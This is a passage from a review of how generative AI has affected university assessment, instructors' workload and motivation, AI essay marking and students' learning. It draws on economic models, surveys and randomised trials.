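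The University of Glasgow adopted a similar division in its *GenAI for Assessment Guidance in Academic Year 2026-27* (2026). Students may not use AI in supervised assessments unless staff expressly allow it. They may generally use it in unsupervised work, which covers most take-home assignments, if they acknowledge it. Staff must tell students in advance which of the two scenarios applies, even for work that doesn't count towards a grade.

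Glasgow also lets course co-ordinators limit AI use in particular unsupervised assignments, which is sensible when a lecturer wants first-year students to struggle through a proof. But these limits bring back the problem of rules that nobody can check, as does requiring students to acknowledge AI use.

Labelling an assignment "open" is not a redesign either. Carrigan's *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes* quotes a warning from Corbin and colleagues that an open lane made up of the old assignments preserves the enforcement illusion. If students may use AI on an ordinary essay question, the grade could reflect anything from their understanding to the price of their chatbot subscription. Ansari distinguishes two claims a university might make about a graduate, that they can do something unaided and that they can produce good work with the tools available.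 An open essay supports the second claim at best, and only if the instructor grades the student's choices as well as the text.

Not every assignment has to be secure. Corbin and colleagues suggest checking students at the level of a course unit or module, so that a few supervised points vouch for the whole while the remaining work serves as practice. This removes the certification problem from the weekly problem set, but it leaves the practice problem, since a student can still delegate every problem set and find out at the supervised point that they have learned little. (How exams and tutorials of this kind have worked in practice belongs to the events of 2026.)

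### Assignments meant to resist AI

Many instructors hoped to avoid supervising students' work by setting take-home tasks that AI couldn't do. The usual suggestions were to ask for personal reflection, discussion of recent events, or logs of how the student had worked, all of which the first version of ChatGPT did poorly.

Of the assignments meant to resist AI, those about recent events failed first. Chatbots in 2022 had no information from after their training data ended, but current ones search the web, and a student can paste in this morning's newspaper article or a transcript of last week's seminar. Assignments asking for personal reflection lasted little longer. A chatbot has no record of a student's work placement, but it can write a plausible account of personal growth from a few details, or make up the details if asked. Instructors can seldom check these details. Isley and colleagues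 found much apparent AI writing in admissions essays, where applicants are supposed to write about themselves.

Process logs look more promising because they record how the work was done instead of the result. An instructor can ask for a document's editing history, where a pasted essay appears all at once. But a student can retype the chatbot's text by hand, and an AI agent that controls a web browser can type it into the document in stages, with pauses and corrections. *Promises and challenges of generative artificial intelligence for human learning* (2024) anticipated that AI able to operate other software could imitate the learning process as well as the product. Perkins and colleagues add that demanding proof of authorship favours students with better AI tools or the technical skill to make their work look independent.

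Ansari separates measures that add temporary friction from those that provide assurance, and logs belong in the first group. Lehmann and colleagues' experiments with blocked copy and paste suggested that friction has some value. A log that makes delegation tedious may push an undecided student towards doing the work, though it can't show whether a student determined to delegate did so.

Some instructors test assignments on a chatbot before setting them. One educator in *Four Years of GenAI* considers an assignment suitable if the tool can't solve it, and *Assessment Design in the GenAI Era* (2026) recommends trying draft questions on current systems. This helps identify questions that a chatbot can answer, but a failed attempt shows only that one model failed with one prompt on one day. Students have weeks to work on an assignment, can ask follow-up questions and may have a newer model.

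A realistic setting does little to make an assignment harder for AI, as an example from the University of Colorado Boulder's *Supporting Student Learning while Reducing Overuse of Gen AI* shows. Students receive data on every undergraduate at the university and have to say whether second-years take more credits than first-years, which statistical test they would use and why, and one limitation of the finding. A current chatbot will propose a t-test for two independent groups, justify it, and note that one semester may be unusual. A good one will also question whether a test is needed, because the data cover all undergraduates rather than a sample. The university recommends such tasks partly because students care more about questions close to their own lives, which is a reason to use them even if AI can complete them.

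Computing teachers faced this problem early, and about 70 of them discussed it at an online workshop in July 2026. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the discussion. One participant said that AI-resistant programming assignments were no longer possible. The facilitator thought they were still possible, but that each would resist AI for perhaps a semester. The workshop produced accounts of what instructors had tried but no measurements.

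One of these instructors had replaced the final project in a systems programming course of 700 students. Students received technical specifications and chose what to build, and she graded a written explanation and a short demonstration video instead of the code. About half the class met or exceeded the standard of a typical final assignment. But failure rates on the in-person tests rose, the code was poor when she finally read it, and marking took an enormous amount of time. She thought the students had "deluded themselves into thinking they were learning", not that they were cheating. This was one course without a comparison group, but it fits the result of the Turkish trial.

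Another instructor set more work than students could finish without AI. The students rebuilt about half of a scaled-down commercial system over a semester and spent ten minutes of each class negotiating what to cut. The design relied on the observation that models handled two interlocking problems badly, so students had to break the project into parts before delegating any of them. Two teams carried on the following semester for no credit. Models will probably lose this weakness, but negotiating scope may still work because students had to defend their choices to the instructor in person.

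### When a student prefers to delegate

*Course design in the age of AI* (2026), by the Stanford University economist Benjamin Davies, presents a mathematical model of the choice that these instructors are trying to influence. In the model, a student faces a series of tasks and either works on each one or delegates it to AI. Working builds skill in proportion to the effort the student puts in, while delegating takes no effort and builds no skill. The student cares only about the output of the current task, and the teacher cares only about how much skill the student has at the end.

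The teacher has one instrument, the effort intensity of each task, a number above 0 and no greater than 1. At 1, only effort counts, as when students differentiate a page of polynomials by a rule they have been given. Near 0, nearly everything depends on skill that the student already has, such as recognising which method a problem calls for. Writing h for effort intensity and m for the student's motivation,

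payoff from working = m × effort^h × skill^(1−h) − effort²/2.

The product of effort and skill is the output, and the last term is the cost of the effort. The student chooses whatever effort makes the payoff largest:

effort = (m × h × skill^(1−h))^(1/(2−h)).

Delegating pays m times the AI's output, at no cost.

For a student with motivation 1 and skill 2, a task with effort intensity 1 gives an output equal to effort and a payoff of effort − effort²/2. The payoff is largest at an effort of 1, where output is 1 and the payoff is 0.5. Without competitive AI, this is the best task the teacher can set for this student, because no other effort intensity draws more effort.

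Now suppose that AI can produce an output of 0.6. This is worse than the student's own work, but the student delegates because doing so gives a payoff of 0.6, while working gives only 0.5 after accounting for the effort. To get the student to work again, the teacher lowers the effort intensity to about 0.864. The task now rewards existing skill a little, so the student can produce about 1.06 with an effort of 0.955, and the payoff from working rises to 0.6. The student is then indifferent between working and delegating, and Davies assumes that an indifferent student works.

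| AI's output | Highest effort intensity at which the student still works | Student's effort |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.864 | 0.955 |
| 0.9 | 0.540 | 0.816 |
| 1.5 | 0.150 | 0.493 |
| 2 or more | none | 0 |

In the model, the teacher's loss grows from small to large as AI gets stronger. Once AI matches the student's skill of 2, no task makes it worthwhile for the student to work. Davies notes that the teacher must then take AI away, for example by having students do the work in person. This theoretical case for supervised practice is strongest for beginners, because AI overtakes their skill first.

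Students build skill during a course, so the best assignments change as it goes on. Without AI, the best course begins with drills that take a lot of effort and gradually moves towards tasks that reward choosing a method. If students are tempted to use AI, they delegate the early drills to it. The teacher therefore starts with tasks that depend more on skill, sets tasks that take more effort as students become harder to tempt, and later reduces the effort again.

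Davies also models AI as helping students who work, by multiplying the effect of their effort. Better AI then speeds up learning for skilled students and slows it for weak ones. In one simulation, doubling the quality of AI cuts the skill a student gains in a five-task course from 1.38 to 1.13. In a twenty-task course, it raises the gain from 6.20 to 7.01, because the student becomes skilled enough to benefit. These numbers illustrate the mechanism, and Davies did not estimate them from data.

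### What the model leaves out

The most doubtful assumption is that AI performs equally well on every kind of task. If it does relatively better on tasks that reward choosing a method, making tasks less effort-intensive also makes delegating them to AI more attractive. Davies acknowledges that the teacher might then have to make tasks more effort-intensive instead. The Colorado statistics question illustrates this problem, because choosing and justifying a test is supposed to be the skilled part, and a chatbot does it readily.

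The student in the model is also unusually short-sighted. Many real students want the skill, or at least know they will face an exam, and Davies expects such students to be more willing to work. Some instructors try to strengthen that motive. In Stanford University's *Economic Analysis I*, Christopher Makler bans AI on problem sets, though nobody enforces the ban. He scores the problem sets in a way that is meant to prepare students for in-person exams, which gives students who take the exams seriously a reason to comply.

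Davies models a course designed for a single student whose skill the teacher knows. In a real class, a task that persuades the weakest students to do the work themselves may require too little effort from the strongest, and he suggests that a teacher might rationally let weak students delegate to AI in order to keep the course demanding for the others. The model also holds motivation constant, although in practice students tire and some tasks carry more marks. It assumes that redesigning a task takes the teacher no work, whereas Chirikov, in Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in 'AI-exposed' degrees*, calls redesign "difficult and time-consuming".

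### Grading standards when students can cheat

Davies's teacher changes the tasks but not the grading. Adilov and Cline (2026), in *The Carrot or the Stick?*, model how hard an instructor should make a course when students can use AI to cheat. Without AI, two strategies can work for an instructor who wants students to learn as much as possible. The "carrot" is an easy course in which moderate effort earns a high grade. The "stick" is a hard course in which students have to work just to pass.

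In their model, student effort falls as AI becomes more capable, and beyond a certain level the threat of failing no longer motivates students. That threat works when students have to work to pass, but capable AI lets them pass without working. If AI would score 70 on the coursework, a pass mark of 60 gives students who are willing to cheat no reason to work. A pass mark of 80 would stop them from passing with AI alone, but it would also fail honest students who could have reached 60 but not 80, and who may now see no point in trying.

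Chirikov reviewed research from before AI that found strict grading improved students' performance. If Adilov and Cline are right, strict grading has lost much of this effect on take-home work, and instructors are left with making courses easier and grades higher. Some may therefore now grade generously because strictness no longer gets students to work harder, and not only to please students or protect their evaluations. Davies's result is less bleak, because students who use AI to support their own effort may work harder as AI improves. Neither result applies to supervised assessment, where an instructor can still set a hard exam and expect students to study for it.

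## 2024 to 2026: what AI did to instructors' workload and motivation

The instructors in these two models always do their best for students' learning, but real instructors may put less effort into a course if students stop doing the work. *College Faculty Perceptions of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (Angehr, Bloem and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 survey of more than 3,000 American faculty by the College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test. One respondent, a psychology lecturer with classes of hundreds, wrote that many students put writing assignments into AI, which made giving feedback "feel like a waste of time". Other instructors have made similar complaints, and the underlying argument is that AI weakens the incentive to teach.

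### Why AI might weaken the incentive

Comments on an essay help a student only if they concern the student's own thinking. For example, a hypothetical instructor who spends 20 minutes on each of 60 essays spends 20 hours in total. If students had AI write 40% of the essays, 8 of those hours went to comments that don't help any student learn. The 40% is only an illustration. In polls, far fewer students admit to handing in unedited AI text, though detectors flagged a higher share of admissions essays.

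The instructor can't skip the 24 delegated essays without knowing which they are. Each comment now has a 60% chance of reaching someone who did the work, and that is a reason to write less for everybody. How much less depends on how quickly extra minutes lose their value. Suppose the value of the comments grows with the square root of the time spent on them:

instructor's payoff = p × k × √t − c × t

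Here t is the minutes per essay, p is the chance that the student wrote it, k is how much the instructor values useful comments, and c is the burden of each minute. The payoff is largest when t = (p × k ÷ 2c)², so the time spent is proportional to the square of p. An instructor who gave 20 minutes when every student wrote their own essay would give 7.2 minutes at p = 0.6. If the value of comments grows with the logarithm of time instead, extra minutes lose value faster and the instructor would give 12 minutes. Either way, the 36 students who did the work also get shorter comments. This is also an illustration, and the curves are not based on data.

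Some students always ignored instructors' comments and a few bought their essays, so the loss is smaller than a comparison with an ideal past suggests. When students use AI for only part of an essay, instructors still have some student work to comment on, but they may not be able to tell which part it is. Nathan Schmidt, a university lecturer, allowed ChatGPT for a couple of semesters if students acknowledged it, and received essays that seemed half human. He told 404 Media's *Teachers Are Not OK*, a collection of first-person accounts from schoolteachers and university staff, that every comment became "a miniature Turing test". He no longer knew when to praise a sentence, because ChatGPT might have written it.

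Enforcing a rule against AI also takes time that instructors could spend on students. Robert Gehl of York University in Toronto, who bans AI in his courses, lists hours of investigation, meetings to confront students, paperwork and disciplinary hearings. He expects to catch only a small percentage of cases, and the Reading test suggests he is right. Instructors who don't enforce the rule save those hours but have to mark work they suspect was written with AI.

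Suspicion also affects honest students. John Dowd, who teaches humanities and social sciences, compares doubtful essays with the thousands of student texts he has read and runs them through detectors he knows to be unreliable. He thinks the resulting mistrust is destructive to his relationship with students. The mistrust is probably mutual. *Mapping Instructors' Attitudes Towards Cheating with AI* (Mohammadi, Keramati and Rismanchian, 2026) quotes a professor who says their students see them as an obstacle and won't even answer when asked how they are doing.

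Another step in the argument is that students now take their questions to a chatbot. Some of those questions would once have gone to an instructor, but others would have gone to a friend or a search engine, and many students would never have asked them. Losing the routine questions might even improve students' remaining conversations with instructors. This is the weakest step because polls of students don't show how many of the questions instructors used to get.

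If AI reduces instructors' pleasure in seeing students improve, their careers offer little to replace it, because universities have never given teaching much weight in promotion. Rob Anthony, who teaches at Hult International Business School, told Fortune about marking, "You're not rewarded for it."

The argument applies mainly to take-home assessment. Ben Prytherch, a statistics professor, moved his writing assignments into class, which gave him more grading. But he told 404 Media that he was "much more motivated to write detailed personal feedback" now that he knew the students had written the text. This fits the argument, though it is only one person's account. Jeffrey Fisher, another contributor, has between 100 and 140 students, some of them in a fully online course without set class times, where in-class writing is impossible. He says he is going through the motions of teaching.

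### What instructors report

*Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025), a report by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), contains the most direct survey question about motivation. The AAUP, which represents academics on matters such as working conditions and academic freedom, invited 5,000 randomly chosen members to take the survey in December 2024, and about 500 did. Of those, 76% said AI had made job enthusiasm at least somewhat worse, 69% said the same of student success and 62% of the teaching environment.

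The 5,000 members invited were chosen at random, but nine in ten didn't answer, and those who were angry about AI had more reason to reply. The survey establishes for certain only that about 380 of the 5,000 had lost enthusiasm. It also doesn't isolate the effect of students' AI use. In the same survey, 71% said that administrators overwhelmingly led decisions about AI, and many complained that nobody had consulted them, so some of the lost enthusiasm may be due to working under those administrators.

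A year later, *The AI Challenge*, a survey by Elon University and the American Association of Colleges and Universities (AAC&U), asked 1,057 American faculty about cheating. Of these, 78% said cheating on their campus had increased since generative AI became widely available, and 57% said it had increased a lot. In their own courses, 73% had dealt with AI cases. Watson and Rainie, who wrote up the results, call the sample non-scientific and warn against generalising from it. Full professors made up 39% of the sample. Only 2% of respondents most often taught classes of more than 100, so the survey mostly left out instructors with large classes, who would find it hardest to check students' work.

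Instructors also disagree about what cheating is, which makes the 78% hard to interpret. Of those surveyed, 52% consider following a detailed AI-written outline cheating, while 29% consider it legitimate. On the same campus, an instructor in the first group will see more cheating than one in the second. The survey is better evidence of the work of setting rules, because respondents know whether they have done it. While 87% had written their own AI policy for students, only 35% said their department had written one.

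The College Board's survey is better evidence about the cause because it has a larger sample and can be broken down by subject. In the survey, 72% of faculty had at least minor trouble managing students' use of AI in the previous year. In English, 60% had regular or frequent incidents that required intervention, compared with 27% in mathematics. Angehr and colleagues attribute the difference largely to how much each subject relies on writing that students do at home. The figures fit that explanation, but English instructors may also be quicker to call something an incident. They were the most negative about AI, with 66% holding a negative view of its use in higher education, compared with 25% in business and communications.

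Some College Board respondents have stopped setting certain kinds of work. A biology professor no longer thinks she can assign research papers, which were the main way her students learned to synthesise material. The psychology lecturer can't supervise the stages of an essay in a class of hundreds, so he relies more on traditional exams, which he thinks serve many students badly. These decisions may be sensible, but they give some students less practice in writing, including those who would have done the work themselves.

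### More work for more instructors than less

D2L's *Instructor Workload*, based on a survey D2L carried out with the consulting firm Tyton Partners, found that AI had increased the workload of 38% of instructors and reduced that of 11%. As reasons for the increase, 71% named concerns about cheating, 61% redesigning assessments and 47% learning to use AI tools. Learning a tool is mostly one-off work, but the other two recur. Redesigned assignments may last only until the next model can do them, as the computing teachers at the 2026 workshop expected.

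D2L sells a learning platform with AI features, so it would gain from a finding that AI saves instructors time. Its finding that more than three times as many reported extra work is therefore fairly credible. But D2L also recommends more training and better integrated AI as the solution, and a workload problem helps to sell both.

Worry about cheating has continued to grow. D2L's *Five findings from the 2026 Time for Class report that surprised us* (2026) summarizes the next edition, which surveyed 1,500 instructors. Preventing cheating was a top challenge for 55% of them, up from 36% two years earlier. Even so, 54% had not significantly changed their teaching or assessment. Another 24% had rebuilt assessments around AI, and 23% had gone back to supervised formats. Many of the 54% presumably worry about cheating but haven't done much about it, perhaps because redesign takes unpaid time.

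### Burnout and lost connection

Chowdhury and Khan (2026), in *Evaluation in the Age of AI*, use the term "pedagogical burnout" for a lasting loss of motivation to teach that sets in when policing replaces teaching. They report that instructors felt like "Digital Prosecutors", who spent hours gathering circumstantial evidence to support detector flags they did not trust. This account comes from open-ended answers in a survey of 20 people, some of them students, at universities in North America and Bangladesh. Chowdhury and Khan present the survey as exploratory and don't say how many respondents described burnout.

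Mohammadi and colleagues searched r/Professors, a Reddit forum for academics, for posts about cheating and AI since late 2022. The search returned about 2.01 million posts and comments, and they read and classified a random sample of 2,000 by hand. They found that instructors had three personal reasons for fighting AI cheating, besides complying with university rules: protecting students' learning, upholding values such as fairness, and protecting their own well-being. Instructors who wrote about well-being described frustration with AI-written essays and the loss of any personal connection to their students.

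The study doesn't count how often each theme appears, so it can't show how many instructors feel this way, and people often go to such forums to complain. But it does complicate the claim that instructors put in less effort when their work becomes less satisfying. One professor grew "sick and tired of wondering" whether a human had written what they were grading and switched to handwritten essays, a change that takes more effort than carrying on.

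*Faculty Experience with Generative AI Integration into the Teaching and Learning Process* (Anders and Akopyan, 2026) draws on interviews from spring 2024 with five instructors in the English and communication programme at the American University of Armenia. All five worried about cheating, and most were also cautiously hopeful. One felt angry, sad and let down when students admitted using AI for a creative writing exercise that carried little weight. Another concluded that AI was writing both the posts and the replies on online discussion boards, and replaced them with in-class quizzes. Two other instructors declined to take part because they strongly opposed AI, so the interviews probably make the department look more hopeful than it was.

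### Feelings, hours and resignations

These surveys and interviews cannot establish that AI caused instructors to put in less effort. Researchers asked people about ChatGPT's effects after its release, with no comparison group. The answers concern what instructors feel or remember, but a demoralised instructor may still mark every essay with care. To measure the effect on effort, researchers would need to record such things as hours spent on comments, the length of those comments and visits to office hours, both before and after ChatGPT. They could then compare AI-exposed courses with others, as the studies of grades do.

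Hours alone would also be a misleading measure. D2L reports that educators spend 26 hours a week on teaching and learning, but gives no earlier figure for comparison. If that number later rose to 28, the extra two hours might be spent on misconduct hearings or on tutoring, and only tutoring would help students learn more. Gehl's and Prytherch's accounts both imply longer hours, but Gehl's implies lower morale and Prytherch's higher.

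Student evaluations wouldn't settle the question either, because Rojas gave two sections the same lectures and got better ratings from the one allowed to use AI.

A rise in resignations since 2022 would be weak evidence about AI unless researchers also asked why people left, because the reasons for leaving are hard to separate. Nobody in 404 Media's collection had quit. Kate Conroy, the contributor who came closest, teaches in a public high school in Philadelphia and said that if she did quit, it would be because of what technology had done to her pupils. Among faculty in the American South, 19.1% don't plan to stay in academia long term, slightly more than the year before, according to Academe Blog's *Results from the 2026 Faculty in the South Survey* (2026). The reasons respondents give include the state of federal research grants and not feeling safe as a teacher.

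### Time saved on preparation

Instructors use AI too, and many like what it does for them. *Understanding the Practices, Perceptions, and (Dis)Trust of Generative AI among Instructors* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 178 instructors at one American university in March 2024 and found that their use of AI for direct teaching tasks was still limited. By summer 2025, 77% of the College Board's respondents had used AI for some part of their job, though nearly half of these users had used it for only one or two purposes. The most common purpose was creating or revising teaching materials (38% of all faculty), followed by detecting plagiarism or dishonesty (33%). A good part of instructors' AI use is therefore a response to their students' use.

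AI seems to save instructors time, mainly in preparation. In the Elon University and AAC&U survey, 28% said that AI had improved the time it takes to prepare and teach classes, and 4% said it had made it worse. Another 47% didn't use AI for this, so slightly more than half of those who did reported an improvement. The results for assessment were much less favourable, with 16% saying that AI had improved the ability to test students' performance and 13% saying it had worsened it.

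These figures are consistent with the complaints because the two concern different parts of the job. A chatbot can draft a quiz or a set of slides in minutes, and the instructor can check the result against their own knowledge. When students use the same chatbot, it is harder for the instructor to work out what they know. Instructors in subjects with plenty of material to prepare and few essays to mark can expect to gain overall, which may partly explain why business and computing faculty view AI more positively than English faculty.

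Anthropic (2025), which makes the chatbot Claude, studied about 74,000 conversations between Claude and people with university email addresses in May and June 2025. Curriculum development accounted for 57% of them, academic research for 13% and assessing students for 7%. An automated tool sorted the conversations into augmentation, where the person and the chatbot work together, and automation, where the chatbot does the task. Conversations about teaching and creating materials were 77.4% augmentation. G. Sue Kasun of Georgia State University works in a similar way with Google's Gemini. In WBHM's *Research, curriculum and grading*, she said she uses it to brainstorm readings and activities, and checks everything it produces.

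Anthropic was studying its own product, and its filter kept only the roughly 1.5% of conversations from university addresses that clearly involved an educator's task. It didn't publish the number of professors behind the 74,000 conversations, so a few heavy users could account for many of them. The data also cover what instructors did with Claude, but not how long the same work would have taken without it. The company mentions a saving of 5.9 hours a week, but that figure comes from a Gallup survey of schoolteachers.

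D2L's figures suggest that heavy users get most of the benefit. Among instructors who used AI daily in their teaching, 36% reported a lower workload, compared with 11% of less frequent users. The 36% may rest on a small group, because D2L's figure for all instructors is also 11%, which is possible only if daily users were a few per cent of the sample. D2L's *From Adoption to Action* (2026) repeats the claim that only daily users see real relief. The causation may run the other way, because people whose work AI can easily do have the most reason to use it every day.

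Even if AI reliably saves instructors time, students may not benefit. A computer science professor in the College Board survey wants to spend the saved hours on one-to-one mentoring and research. Promotion rewards the research, so instructors have a good career reason to spend the time there. That choice becomes easier if AI also makes marking feel pointless.

Some instructors, though, have become more enthusiastic about teaching. One business professor replaced research papers with applied projects in which students are encouraged to use AI. The professor used to call this cheating and now calls it "intelligent learning". Anthony felt in early 2023 that his class was a waste of time, but by mid-2025 he had concluded that AI was helping more than it was hurting. A Northeastern University professor told Anthropic that AI had made it practical to build custom simulations for students. Instructors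 like these now also have the pleasure of making things for their classes that they couldn't make before.

### How well AI marks essays

Preparation is easier to hand over to AI than marking. If AI could also mark well, an instructor with 60 essays could save all 20 hours of marking, including the 8 that help nobody. The most detailed recent test of AI marking is OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, from a project led by the Cambridge psychologist Deborah Talmi. The researchers collected 761 officially marked psychology essays that 125 volunteers had submitted for their degrees at three British universities between 2022 and 2025. A human examiner had given each official mark. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash) then marked the essays, and the researchers combined the three results.

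| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 133 | 172 | 456 |
| Type of work | Supervised exams | Exams and coursework | Coursework |
| Same degree class as the human marker | 63% | 53% | 35% |
| Average gap between marks, out of 100 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Agreement corrected for chance | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The last row is a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa, which allows for the agreement that two markers would reach by luck:

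kappa = 1 − (observed squared disagreement ÷ squared disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Disagreements are squared, so a gap of two steps counts four times as much as a gap of one. Two human markers often reach only moderate agreement on essays, so it is unrealistic to expect a machine to score 1. OpRaise describes the Cambridge result as close to the level of two human markers and the other two results as clearly below it.

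On average, weighted by the number of essays, the AI gave the same class as the examiner about 44% of the time. The figure for new essays may be a little lower, because the researchers chose the best prompts using 153 of the same 761 essays. A university also can't assume that the most favourable result applies to its own students. The researchers suspect that the AI did best at Cambridge because marks there fell in the narrowest range. A marker who gives nearly every essay a middling mark will often be right when most essays deserve one.

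The models tended to give middling marks. On average, every model gave several points less than the human marker to essays the human had marked at 75, a solid first, and several points more to those marked at 50. Part of this would happen with any second marker, because a mark of 75 is partly luck and a second opinion will on average be closer to the middle. But a second human's marks would usually be about as spread out as the first's, while the spread of the models' marks was only about half to four-fifths that of the human marks. This bunching does the most harm at the edges of the mark range, where a few points decide whether a student gets a first or fails.

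The models also gave higher marks to essays that were longer or had more varied vocabulary, more complex sentences or more linking words, although these features had almost no relation to the human marks. The effects were small, but a student who knew about them could get a higher mark without understanding any more psychology. The researchers treated OpRaise's human marks as correct, but those marks may also have been biased.

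Consistency is a poor guide to accuracy in AI marking. When the researchers had the models mark 100 essays again over five days, Gemini and Claude repeated their marks at least 98% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did 84% of the time. The three models agreed with one another more closely than with the human examiners. An instructor who gets similar marks from two chatbots may take that as confirmation that the mark is right, but the chatbots share a preference for fluent, average-looking work.

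Students in the focus groups objected to AI marking for reasons that better accuracy would not remove. Some would feel cheated if AI marked their work, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*. Staff worried about losing what they learn from marking about how students think, which they use to plan their teaching. Without a length limit, the AI's written feedback was three to eight times as long as the human comments. When the researchers limited it to the same length, participants found it difficult to tell the two apart.

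### When AI writes what AI marks

Few instructors say they use AI for marking. In the Elon University and AAC&U survey, 88% had never graded student work with it and 2% did so a lot, while 71% considered it cheating for an instructor to grade essays with AI. The College Board found that 12% had used it for grading or assessment. Instructors may under-report a practice that most of their colleagues consider cheating, just as students under-report their own cheating. Anthony, speaking from his own observations, called automated grading "more and more pervasive" among professors.

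Anthropic found a 48.9% automation rate in conversations about assessment, which made up only 7% of the total and included keeping student records. This doesn't show that professors let Claude do half of their marking, though some people read it that way. It's also unclear whether any of Claude's marks reached a student. The 22 Northeastern faculty whom Anthropic surveyed, all early adopters of AI, rated grading as the task AI did worst.

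A student at Northeastern filed a formal complaint and demanded a tuition refund after discovering that her professor was secretly using AI. *‘It’s just bots talking to bots’* (Nolan, 2025) describes the complaint as part of a wider irritation among students, who can be penalized for using AI while their professors are not. The professor had used AI to generate course notes, so the case provides little evidence about marking, but it shows that instructors who hide their AI use lose trust much as students do. Ron Martinez, who teaches English at the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, tells his classes at the start how and why he uses AI.

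Marc Watkins of the University of Mississippi describes a "nightmare scenario" in which students have AI write their papers and teachers have AI grade them. Each side has less reason to do the work itself if it expects the other to use AI. Anthony has heard colleagues say they would not waste time reading essays that students had used AI to write.

An AI marker would probably also favour AI-written essays, since chatbots produce the length, vocabulary and smooth connections that OpRaise's models rewarded. One teaching assistant, who had 70 to 90 papers to grade while studying full-time and working another job, gave ChatGPT the marking criteria and an example of a good paper, then edited the results. The assistant told Nolan that ChatGPT graded an obviously AI-written paper "really, really well". One paper is weak evidence, but if the effect is general, students who have AI write their essays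 would gain marks over those who write less polished essays themselves. The teaching assistant had to read the obviously AI-written papers to mark them down for missing evidence and citations.

A safer arrangement is to have AI check a human's marking. Martinez marks first, then gives a chatbot the same criteria and looks at the disagreements. In a few cases the chatbot's mark was higher than his, and he realised that he had undervalued a student who never spoke in class. He changed several grades, mostly upwards. OpRaise suggests a similar use, in which a person looks at an essay again if the two marks are far apart. This may make the marks fairer, but it doesn't save any of the instructor's 20 hours, because he or she still reads all 60 essays.

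## 2025 to 2026: what students can do when the AI is taken away

Instructors who feel their comments on AI-written essays are wasted assume that the students who submitted those essays learned less. The trial in Türkiye supported this assumption, but only for secondary pupils over a few practice sessions. In 2025 and 2026 researchers tested it on more people, over longer periods and in ordinary courses. In most of these studies, people worked with AI and were then tested without it.

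### What counts as dependence

A student depends on AI in a harmful way if they do worse on an unaided test than a similar student who hasn't used it, give up sooner on hard problems, or study less. Researchers can measure these effects, whereas a student who says they depend on ChatGPT may mean only that they use it every day. Giving up sooner and studying less matter mostly because they lead to lower scores later.

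A low score without AI can mean that a student has lost a skill or that they never built it. A student who had a chatbot write every proof in their first proof course, for example, never learned to write them. Nearly all the studies below concern the failure to build a skill, because they test people on material they were still learning or practising.

Students' own reports of their reliance on AI are a poor substitute for these measurements. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of the behaviour and written work of 70 undergraduates. About 20% relied heavily on chatbots for every written assignment in a philosophy course. More than half of the students whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it.

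### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the first trial, participants had 15 fraction problems to solve. Half had an assistant based on GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution in advance, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the result. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right.

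The second trial also used fractions, and the third used reading comprehension questions from SAT practice material.

| Last three problems, without AI | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
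| Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their first trial. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could solve that many without knowing any fractions. The rule helped remove 43 people from the control group and only six from the AI group, so the AI group kept more weak participants. In the second trial, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took beforehand without AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

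The evidence that people do worse is fairly strong, since the result held up in the corrected trial and in reading. The evidence that they give up sooner comes from the flawed first trial and the small reading trial, where the researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip.

In the second trial, 61% of the people with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The 37 people who said they had ignored the assistant solved 89%. Ignoring it can't have taught them fractions, so they must have differed from the people who chose to use it. The same is probably true, to a lesser degree, of those who asked for hints. All the groups had done about equally well on the short test beforehand, but it had only three easy problems,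 which can't measure motivation well.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation for the lower scores is that the control group had practised more, having worked through 11 or 12 problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake. The trials lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately, so the researchers can't tell whether the effect would last until the next day.

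### After 45 days

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, André Barcaui of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study artificial intelligence with or without access to ChatGPT. The students took a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group averaged 5.75 out of 10 and the others 6.85, according to ScienceAlert's *Study Finds ChatGPT May Help You Learn Faster, But There's a Catch*.

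*ChatGPT acts as a "cognitive crutch" that weakens memory, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes faster learning at first and weaker recall weeks later. The test was a surprise, so neither group had a reason to revise for it, and the gap probably reflects what the students had originally learned. If the ChatGPT group also spent less time on the material, that could explain part of the difference. This was one trial in one subject, with about 60 students in each group.

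*Your brain and ChatGPT*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), drew more attention in 2025 than any of these trials, though its evidence was weaker. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 participants write essays over four sessions. One group used only ChatGPT, another searched the web, and a third had no tools. The researchers recorded the participants' brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG). Those who wrote with ChatGPT had weaker connectivity between brain regions and more trouble recalling their own arguments. The researchers called this "cognitive debt".

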